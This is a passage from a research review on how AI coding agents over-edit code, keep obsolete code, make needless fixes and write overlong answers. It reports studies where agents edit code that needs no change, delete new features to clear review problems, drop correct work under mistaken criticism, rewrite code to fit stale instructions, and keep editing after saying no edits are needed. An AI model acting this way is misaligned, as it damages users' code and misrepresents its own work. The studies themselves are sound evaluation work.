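def greeting(name):
    if name.startswith("Mc"):
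        return "Dear " + name
    name = name.title()
    return "Dear " + name
```

Both versions pass a test that uses "McDonald", but the second still turns "DeVries" into "Devries". The next person who edits the function also has to work out why it treats some names differently.

The researchers sorted 550 Guard-and-Go patches, including some that failed the tests, into ten forms. The most common form, at 40.2%, was the one in the example, where a new condition handles the reported case and the old code still runs for everything else. Another 17.3% added an exception for one kind of input without changing the general rule, and 7.8% caught the errors that the old code raised and returned a default value. Only 1.8% left the old code where it could no longer run, so most of the code that the models kept was still in use.

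Guard-and-Go patches aren't always larger than the developer's. Of those that passed, 61.1% were larger, but the share was 97.8% for GLM-4.6 and 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly half of Opus 4.5's were smaller, since adding a short condition can take fewer lines than removing a long piece of code.

Guard-and-Go patches passed the tests 72.2% of the time, compared with 85.2% for patches that removed or replaced most of the old logic. That may be because models resort to a guard on harder tasks. The count depends on a language model's labels, although the model had to quote the lines that supported each one. One researcher checked 50 of the patches and found that each matched its label, but didn't assess whether the patches were worse than the developers' versions.

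### Is keeping the code a mistake?

The answer depends on the case. In the greeting function, the middle line also turns "anna" into "Anna", so if some customers type their names in lower case, deleting it creates a new problem and the guard is a clumsy but reasonable fix. Projects also sometimes keep old behaviour on purpose so that other people's programs keep working. A bug report may not mention either reason for keeping the code.

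Ebrahimi and colleagues added removal checks to 34 tasks. The results show that newer models also keep old code, but don't resolve the question. With the checks, overall success fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. All four models did worse, with drops ranging from 17.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol (61.8% to 44.1%) to 23.5 for GLM-5.2 (76.5% to 52.9%).

The way the researchers chose these tasks makes a large drop more likely. They picked the most important deletion in each of 63 deletion-heavy tasks and set aside the 24 tasks where an existing test already covered it. They built a working check for 34 of the other 39, so all 34 had a gap in their original tests. The results show how often models leave code in when no test would catch it, but not how often tests have such gaps. The share of tasks with a gap, 39 of 63, is a better guide to that, and it suggests that gaps are common when a repair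 involves a lot of deletion.

The checks also require one particular removal. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from pull requests can be too strict because people wrote them to validate a specific change, not to define a standard that any good solution would meet. A removal check is too strict by design, since it rejects a sound repair that keeps the line. It can also be too lenient, because it compares lines of text and might pass a model that reworded the old logic but kept it. We would learn more by asking the projects' maintainers whether the retained code should have been removed than by adding more automatic checks.

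### Undoing an agent's patch one block at a time

Agents can make a codebase larger than necessary by adding code they don't need, as well as by leaving old code in. Goel and colleagues at Microsoft studied whether agents need the code they add. They examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

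The team first replays each run's edits in order and records which step last changed each line. It drops any run whose replay doesn't reproduce the submitted patch, about 3% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. It then sorts the patch's blocks into code, tests, documentation, settings, and changes to comments or formatting. Finally, it undoes each block to see whether the tests still pass without it, and traces the block to the step it came from.

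In the paper's example, a function that reads dates crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. While investigating, an agent adds an input type check and a line that logs debugging information. It then writes the fix and renames a variable. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so one of the four blocks is needed and the necessity precision is 0.25. Two of the three unneeded blocks came from debugging.

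### Larger patches, but not much more code

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the difference disappears when test files are excluded. The ratio then falls to 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers did. The 2.33 figure also overstates the difference a little, because the benchmark stores the developers' tests separately and the comparison doesn't count them.

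Goel and colleagues count a block of changes as an "extra edit" if it changes a test file or if the task's tests still pass without it. Of these extra edits, 61% were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation and 5% to comments or formatting. Edits to tests automatically count as extra, even though a reviewer might well want them. The benchmark resets the test files before it scores a patch, so undoing those edits doesn't change the score.

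Many of the agents' tests were useful, so counting all their lines as bloat would be misleading. The team put 1,962 small bugs into the patched code of 271 tasks and ran different sets of tests to see how many each caught. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

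For code, the average necessity precision was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no significant difference. The three that left more were all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. The models' necessity precision ranged from 0.765 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.946 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Claude Sonnet 5 left an average of 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23.

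Patches with a single block of code inflate these averages because they always score 1. Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's had only one block. Among patches with at least two blocks, the averages fall to 0.729 for developers and about 0.75 for agents. The agents still score slightly higher, but about a quarter of the blocks in an average patch of this kind are not needed to pass the tests.

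The choice of agent program made little difference. On the same tasks, three of the models averaged 0.926 in Claude Code and 0.923 in Copilot CLI.

### A stricter check reverses the result

The team also checked the agents' unneeded code blocks with the kind of small scripts it had used on the developers' blocks. It compared three versions of the program: one with the agent's full patch, one with the block undone, and one with the developer's patch. Among the 3,559 blocks it could check:

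- In 35.5%, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch. The block did something that the developer's patch also did and no test covered.
- In 44.6%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block. The agent had changed something that the developer left alone.
- In 11.5%, undoing the block made no difference to what the program did. These were mostly redundant checks.
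- In the remaining 8.4%, the results were mixed or the developer's version matched neither.

Whether agents or developers come out ahead depends on which of these blocks count as needed.

| A block of code counts as needed if undoing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's version has | 0.925 | 0.970 |
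| makes a test fail, or changes the program's behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

On the middle standard, 12 of the 18 models did significantly worse than the developers and none did better. That standard favours developers, and it penalises an agent for sensibly handling an extra case. The last standard is too easy to meet, because it counts even a harmful change in behaviour as needed.

The middle row probably comes closest to what we mean by over-editing. In that row, about 7.5% of the code blocks in an agent's average patch appear unneeded, compared with 3% for developers, though the agents' figure is probably somewhat too high. Most of these blocks change what the program does, so a reviewer can't safely ignore them.

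About 43% of the blocks that fail the ordinary test-based check are outside every function the developer's patch changed, compared with 18% of all the agents' code blocks. No human reviewers have yet judged whether the blocks should be removed, but the team has prepared a sample for them to review.

### Longer tasks

The DeepSWE tasks mostly involve building new features, and their patches contain about six times as many blocks. Here 58% of the extra edits were to code and only 26% were to tests. Necessity precision averaged 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. Two models were significantly worse than the developers, and none was significantly better.

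Models that solved more of the DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code. Across 17 models, the share of tasks solved had a rank correlation of −0.59 with necessity precision, which is higher when a patch has less unneeded code. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved 67.3% of the tasks with a precision of 0.749, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49.6% with 0.866. The researchers adjusted for which tasks each model had solved, since stronger models solve harder tasks that might need bigger patches, and the correlation was still −0.52. Stronger models may leave more unneeded code because handling many extra cases helps them pass tests they can't see. The researchers found no such relationship on SWE-bench Verified.

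The DeepSWE scores are based on the tasks' tests alone, without the stricter check, so they probably overstate how much code is unneeded.

### Unneeded code comes from the fix itself

Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues recorded a prediction that leftovers from debugging would make up at least 40% of the unneeded edits. On SWE-bench Verified, such leftovers made up 3.9% of the unneeded code blocks (154 of 3,987). The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while making the fix and 11% while revising it. On DeepSWE, debugging accounted for 3.7% of the unneeded code.

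The true share may be a little higher, because the method assigns a block to the fix if the agent wrote it while debugging and later edited it as part of the fix. A language model also labelled most of the steps, and a second model agreed with 84.4% of the labels in a large sample. But even with considerable error, debugging would still account for a small part of the total. Agents mostly remove their temporary code before they finish, so pruning a patch afterwards means removing parts of the agent's intended fix.

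### Missed deletions and unneeded additions

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that models leave in a good deal of code that developers remove, while Goel and colleagues found that most of what agents write is needed. Both can be right because the first study measured what should have been removed, and the second measured whether the agents' changes were necessary.

A patch can score well on one measure and badly on the other, as the greeting function shows. The Guard-and-Go version adds two neighbouring lines, which count as one block. Undoing that block brings back "Mcdonald", so the block is needed and the necessity precision is 1. But the developer deleted one line and the model deleted none, so the deletion recall is 0.

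GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 appear in both studies. On SWE-bench Verified, they had a necessity precision of 0.924 and 0.912, significantly better than the developers on the same tasks. In the experiment with removal checks, each model passed the original tests on 21 of the 34 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol kept the code that the developer removed in 6 of its passing patches, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 7. These are small numbers from tasks with known gaps in their tests, but they show that the same model can add little unneeded code and still leave old code behind.

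Missed deletions might help explain why the median model changed fewer lines of code than the developers. A patch that leaves an obsolete function in place changes fewer lines than one that removes it. This is a guess, because the line counts don't separate additions from deletions.

For bug fixes, the evidence that agents keep too much code is stronger than the evidence that they add much more than people do. Most failures on CanItDelete, which asks only for deletions, also left some of the target in place.

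### What maintainers would accept

Tests and developers' patches are both stand-ins for the judgment of a project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The agents used five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

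The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original developers' patches and accepted 68% of them, even though the projects had merged them all. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. The adjusted scores were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than the models' benchmark scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches.

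The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. They rejected others for poor code quality, which includes both wordy code and code that doesn't follow the project's conventions. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than Anthropic's models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality. But the categories are too broad to show how many patches they rejected for needless additions or missed deletions.

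The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompts might fix many of the quality problems. Unlike most of the agents that Goel and colleagues studied, this older set left some temporary debugging files behind. METR removed them before the review because nobody had told the agents to delete them.

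*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, to turn maintainers' standards into an automatic benchmark. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Maintainers decide which requirements would block a merge, and a patch gets zero if it fails any of them. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements it meets.

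Unlike SWE-bench Verified, FrontierCode can penalize both over-editing and missed deletions. A task can limit how many lines and files a patch changes and its net growth in lines, and can list files that the patch must delete. In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The program's output was the same, but the patch failed a blocking requirement because a later change to the function would affect only part of the warning.

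Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blocking requirements. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. This makes it useful alongside measures that reward small patches, which can favor patches that do too little. At its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%.

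The overall scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from unnecessary changes, missed deletions or plain errors. Outsiders can't easily find out, because Lu and colleagues said that, to keep the tasks out of training data, they had no plans to publish them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the previous version scored a run zero if the agent consulted sources containing the solution.

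### What happens when agents keep extending their own code

Leftover code in a single patch does little harm, but it could build up as agents repeatedly edit the same code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then later adds support for other languages, more complex search patterns and automatic corrections. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but no tests and no record of its earlier reasoning.

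The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity piles up in a few complicated functions. It is based on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent routes through a function. A function with no branches has a CC of 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. For each function $f$,

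$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with CC above 10}}{\text{total mass of all functions}}.$$

Suppose a program has one 25-line function with a CC of 16 and five 16-line functions with a CC of 2. The large function has a mass of 16 × √25 = 80, and each small one has a mass of 2 × √16 = 8. The total mass is 120, so the erosion is 80/120 ≈ 0.67. If an agent keeps adding branches to the large function instead of reorganizing the program, erosion rises.

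Across 15 models, erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. No model passed all the tests at every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, the highest share of any model, and also had the lowest average erosion (0.49) and verbosity (0.32). Claude Opus 4.7 passed every test at 8.2% of the stages, with an erosion of 0.76 and a verbosity of 0.48. The model that solved the most therefore also wrote the tidiest code, the reverse of the pattern on DeepSWE. But necessity precision and verbosity measure different things, because the code for a feature that no test requires can still be concise.

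Instructions to write good code cut initial verbosity by up to 34.8%, but the code then got worse at about the same rate as without them. The instructions also raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. Results were more encouraging for short functions, where Zhu and colleagues found that one added sentence reduced over-editing without reducing the number of repairs. A request to write clean code may be too vague to make an agent reorganize what it wrote earlier.

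Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded, and it got worse faster. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers based their patterns of wasteful code partly on what agents tend to write and may have missed habits more typical of people. The agents also built small programs from scratch without feedback from tests or reviewers, while the open-source projects had years of both.

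The increase within each run is more convincing because the comparison is with the same agent's earlier code. But neither measure counts missed deletions directly, since code can become more verbose when an agent adds duplicates, fails to remove old code, or does both.

GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, looked for similar trends in ordinary software projects. Its 2026 report, *The Maintainability Gap*, which Ebrahimi and colleagues cite, covers 623 million code changes. Edits that removed or updated code more than a year old fell by 74% after 2023, while constructs that hide errors became 47% more common.

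The timing of GitClear's trends fits the spread of AI coding tools, but the trends don't isolate the effect of AI. A growing number of new projects would have a similar effect, because they have little old code to edit. The 74% figure also combines removing old code with updating it, so it doesn't show how far deletion declined. GitClear also has a commercial interest, since companies worried about code quality are its potential customers.

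## Tasks where the right response is to change or add nothing

In every repair task so far, something was wrong with the code. Real projects also get reports of bugs that someone has already fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier research that found duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports. Automated code reviewers also miss existing fixes. In one case from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which is about developers' replies to such reviewers, a developer pointed out that the code four lines above already handled the problem.

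### Bug reports whose fix is already in the code

Gloaguen and colleagues built a benchmark called FixedBench to test whether agents notice that a bug has already been fixed. It uses 200 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent gets the original bug report and the project with its history, in which the latest commit is the developer's fix. The correct response is to change nothing except tests, comments or documentation, so memorizing the developer's patch doesn't help.

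The five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The team then tried four prompts on two of the models. The last two columns of the table show how often the same prompts led to a working fix when the bug was still there.

| Prompt | Correct abstention, Sonnet 4.6 | Correct abstention, GPT-5.4 mini | Real bugs fixed, Sonnet 4.6 | Real bugs fixed, GPT-5.4 mini |
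|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

Adding only a request to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that models have an "action bias" and abstain reliably only when the prompt presents doing nothing as a success. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents were following instructions, since the reproduction prompt still included an instruction to fix the bug, while the last prompt included one to change nothing if the bug was gone.

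Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 made needless edits in 70 of the 200 tasks. The records of its attempts show that it acknowledged the bug was already fixed in only about 18 of those, which suggests that it mostly failed to notice. With the reproduction prompt, it noticed more often (79.5% of tasks, up from 68.0%) but abstained no more often, so in some tasks it must have noticed and edited anyway. These counts are rough because GPT-5.4 labelled the records and missed a quarter of the labels that people assigned.

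Checking first helps agents avoid needless edits. Sonnet 4.6 had looked at the project's history in 63.8% of the attempts where it abstained, but in only 31.4% of those where it made needless edits. When the researchers deleted the history and left the agents to install the project's packages themselves, the rate of correct abstention fell to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.

Some of the edits that FixedBench counts as failures may have been reasonable. In 87.1% of the attempts with needless edits, Sonnet 4.6 fixed a problem similar to the reported one, and some of those problems may have been real. A maintainer might still prefer to get such fixes as a separate proposal. In 47.1% of the attempts, the agent made a change that didn't affect what the program does.

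### Half-fixed bugs

An agent that abstains more often will also sometimes abstain when it should act. To measure this, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the developer's fix in 150 tasks with a failed attempt by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly abstained in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the prompt that allowed abstention, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

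Both models therefore abstained at least as often on half-fixed bugs as on fully fixed ones. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the models react to signs of earlier work on a bug and don't check well whether the fix works. It also complicates the idea of an action bias, since the same models usually left half-fixed bugs alone. The bugs were hard for them even without the failed patch, when they fixed only about a quarter. With the patch, they fixed fewer than a tenth.

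More reasoning made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstention rate rose from 61.5% at the lowest of four effort settings to 65.8% at the highest, well within the margin of error. The rate was 60.5% in the main experiment, which apparently used the same setup as the highest-effort run.

Permission to stop also matters when a task is impossible. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents repair tasks with obstacles that only a person could remove, such as read-only files. Many agents kept trying until they ran out of steps. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions that made this acceptable, cut the share of runs that ended this way from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents also handed over a few tasks they could have finished.

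### Reviews of correct changes

Newer models also edit code that needs no editing. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked Claude Code to review pull requests, fix any problems they introduced and keep the changes minimal. Five of the pull requests had no planted defect, and each model reviewed each one five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 100% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. In the other 20%, Fable 5.1 deleted the new feature.

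Five pull requests is a small sample, and a reviewer can usually find something to improve in any code. The wording also implied that there was something to fix. When the agents were instead told to fix whatever an automatic checker reported, and it reported nothing, they changed nothing in all 75 runs. Wynter acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of the checker and the different instructions. Wynter's company also makes the checker.

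The deletions show that models do not always avoid removing code. In 125 runs without the checker on 25 other pull requests that did contain planted defects, Fable 5.1 removed the new feature 44 times, more often than either smaller model did. Deleting new code is an easy way to clear a problem that the code introduced, and no older code depends on it yet.

### Asking for more refactoring ten times

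Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. It has no natural end, so an agent has to judge when to stop. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgment with 50 short Java programs for standard algorithms and 10 larger student programs with high grades. Another language model played a developer who asked for refactoring ten times in a row but never said what to change or why. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agents left the code alone in only 454 turns (15%).

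The researchers define six signals of over-compliance. The figures below are averages for the algorithm programs unless stated otherwise.

- **Changes before the first stop.** A stop is a turn without an edit. Before their first one, agents changed between 8.2 times the program's original length (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 31 times (GPT-5.4).
- **Changes after the first stop.** Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns, but then changed another 6.7 times the original length, the most of any model.
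- **Edits despite a claim that none are needed.** The share of such claims that came with an edit ranged from 4.0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On the student programs it reached 71.7% for Opus 4.8.
- **Additions later removed.** GPT-5.5 added and then deleted 1.5 functions or classes per program, and GPT-5.4 did so with 13.
- **Deletions later reversed.** This was rare. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest figure, at 1.3 per program.
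- **Repeated changes to the same functions or classes.** About a quarter of the GPT models' changes were to parts they had already changed, compared with 3.7% of Opus 4.8's.

The third signal is weaker than it looks. The researchers searched for key phrases to find the claims, and when tuning the search they treated every match in a turn with an edit as a false alarm. The signal then counts the remaining matches in turns with edits as contradictions. But an agent could match the search without contradicting itself if it made a last edit and reported that the code now needed no further work.

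The first request probably deserved an edit. Measures of complexity and poor design improved sharply after the first turn, then levelled off, while the classes became more dependent on each other. In later turns, the agents often identified that nothing useful was left to do. When they stopped, they refused outright in 83% of cases and said the code was already good in nearly half. But they often started again when the next turn brought another request, and none of the models stopped for good. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to please users at the expense of good judgment.

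More reasoning didn't solve the problem, and on a binary search program GPT-5.5 undid more of its own work at higher effort settings. Concrete requests modelled on those of experienced developers led to even more changes, though edits that someone specifically asked for can hardly count as mistakes. When every message from the developer was just "refactor", some agents identified the exchange as a test.

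The needless edits mostly made the programs bigger. On the algorithm programs, Opus 4.8 added 42 functions or classes on average and removed 7, while GPT-5.4 added 48 and removed 16. Some of this imbalance was inevitable, because a short program doesn't contain much to remove. But the student programs had at least 1,395 lines each, and GPT-5.5 still moved code into a new function or class 22.6 times per program and merged one back only 0.1 times. This is some of the clearest evidence of an additive bias in code, because the request favoured neither adding nor removing.

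### Is it a fault to obey?

People who ask for an edit usually want one, and someone who asks again may be unhappy with the first result. Refactoring is also partly a matter of taste. An agent that refused every vague request would be irritating and often wrong. Jiang and colleagues accept that their simulated developer is a worst case, since real users eventually say what they want or give up.

On the other hand, a user who can't read the code relies on the agent to say when more changes would be pointless. Making a pointless edit is defensible if the agent first tells the user that it's pointless. Silently making the fifth round of such edits is harder to defend, and undoing earlier work without being asked is worse. Asking the user for a concrete goal seems best, and the agents did this in 61% of the turns in which they made no edit.

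*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested Google's Gemini agents on a mixture of valid bug reports and mistaken complaints. Telling the agents to be more stubborn made them abandon correct work less often, but only because they also rejected valid criticism. The agents did better when they wrote down what they had checked, and how sure they were, before reading the complaint. In one set of patch reviews, mistaken criticism made the agents abandon correct work in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases, depending on the model. With the written record, they did so in at most 0.23% of cases. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little.

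Following instructions can also break code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents projects whose written instructions no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote code to fit the outdated instructions, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. Claude Code never did this, and Codex stopped doing it after the researchers added one sentence telling agents to follow the code.

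### Repairing programs that already work

Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether the programs still worked after ten rounds of refactoring. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, September 2026), which tested repeated repair, suggests that repeated edits could have broken some of them. The experiment used C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, 40 for each of 20 problems, some correct and some faulty. In each round, a model looked for bugs in the previous round's version of each program and fixed what it found, with no record of earlier rounds.

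The researchers measured the chance that one round fixes a faulty program (the repair rate) and the chance that it breaks a correct one (the damage rate). The table shows the damage rate for programs that started out correct and the repair rate for programs that started out faulty, both averaged over all rounds.

| Model | Way of editing | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One fix at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% |
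| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file rewritten | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One fix at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file rewritten | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Suppose 50 of 100 programs are correct, and Gemini makes one fix at a time at these average rates. One round breaks about 15 of the correct programs and repairs about one of the faulty ones, so the number of correct programs falls from 50 to about 36.

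The result is less clear when the model rewrites the whole file. In a second set of runs, with some randomness in the models' word choice, the damage and repair rates for whole-file editing were both below 2%. And when Gemini had repaired a program that started out faulty, it broke the program again at a rate of 7.3% per round, lower than its repair rate of 10.1%. Wang-Lin and colleagues therefore describe damage and repair as similar for whole-file edits and find damage substantially higher only for single fixes.

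Some programs switched back and forth between versions. In one case, Gemini changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, and so on indefinitely.

Unlike most of the prompts in FixedBench, these included a warning that the program might have no bugs, and the single-fix prompt gave the model a way to report that, but the option evidently wasn't enough. The models also had no description of what the program was supposed to do, and without one even a good programmer would struggle to tell a bug from an unusual design. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence of how a modern agent with a bug report and tests would perform.

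Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that distinguishes programs the model classifies as buggy from those it classifies as correct. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired no faulty ones. This is an extreme version of the trade-off that prompts produced on FixedBench.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested repairs to formal specifications, which are precise descriptions of a problem that a computer can check. Repairs based on a language model's own diagnosis broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct (1,006 of 8,559), and broke more specifications than they fixed. When a program with fixed rules did the diagnosis, repairs broke 1.3% of the correct specifications.

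### Answers longer than the question needs

In conversation, the equivalent of a needless edit is text the user didn't need. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures this with YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts. Of these, 60 are unclear messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, 126 are factual questions with a short answer, and 118 are requests for one line of code.

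For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They cut each answer down as far as they could, and they rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient. For an unclear message, the answer is usually a short request for clarification. If the shortest sufficient answer to prompt $i$ has $B_i$ characters and the model's answer has $L_i$, then

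$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max(0,\ L_i - B_i).$$

For example, the command `wc -l file.txt` counts the lines in a file and has 14 characters. A model that adds an explanation, for a total of 173 characters, scores 159. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores for the three kinds of prompt.

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
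|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest of the 76 models, did best overall. GPT-5 did best on factual questions and Grok 4 Fast on code, where its median excess was 1.5 characters. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). Switching on reasoning barely changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it halved the score of DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled that of Qwen-Plus.

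Models' tendency to add unnecessary text is clearest when a message is unclear. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, the element molybdenum and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking what the user wanted. GPT-5's scores suggest a similar problem, since it answered factual questions with almost no excess text but wrote a few hundred extra characters when there was no question to answer.

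YapBench measures what models do when they aren't asked for short answers, so its scores don't show whether the models could have been brief, just as over-editing by default didn't mean that models couldn't preserve code. Some of the extra text is useful. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro explained why the answer is Antarctica and not the Sahara, which many readers would want to know. Borisov and colleagues set up a live leaderboard for newer models, but figures for models from 2026 don't appear to have been published.

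The benchmark doesn't check answers for accuracy, so it misses errors that models introduce by writing more than necessary. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury but added that Pluto is larger, which is false.

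## Shortening, simplifying and correcting text

YapBench's prompts don't ask for brevity, but people who ask for an edit usually say what they want, such as a length of 200 words, a version for beginners, or corrections with no other changes. These requests make it easier to judge whether a model removed too much or too little. Over-deletion is harder to notice in prose than in code, because a paragraph that loses a fact still reads well, while a program that loses a line it needs will often crash.

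### Keeping to a word limit

Models keep to short word limits fairly well. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Each model answered every question five times at each of six length settings. The table shows the average word count for five of the models.

| Model | Limit of 50 | Limit of 100 | Limit of 200 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
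|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 94 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 96 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 92 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 88 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 63 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

Every model's average length was below every limit, though some answers may have exceeded the limit. The first three models in the table used at least 90% of each limit up to 200 words, while Grok 4 used 54% of the 200-word limit.

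With a 1,000-word limit, all eight models wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as they did with no limit. A number in the prompt evidently works partly as a target, so setting a generous limit to keep a text short may make it longer.

Exact lengths are much harder. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on requests for between 16 and 8,192 words. For requests to write an exact number of words, they calculated the relative error $d$ and turned it into a score:

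$$d = \frac{\text{words written} - \text{words requested}}{\text{words requested}}, \qquad \text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

A text that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. Zhang and colleagues penalize short texts more because a user can delete extra words. That may be reasonable for someone who wants a long draft, but it favours models that write too much.

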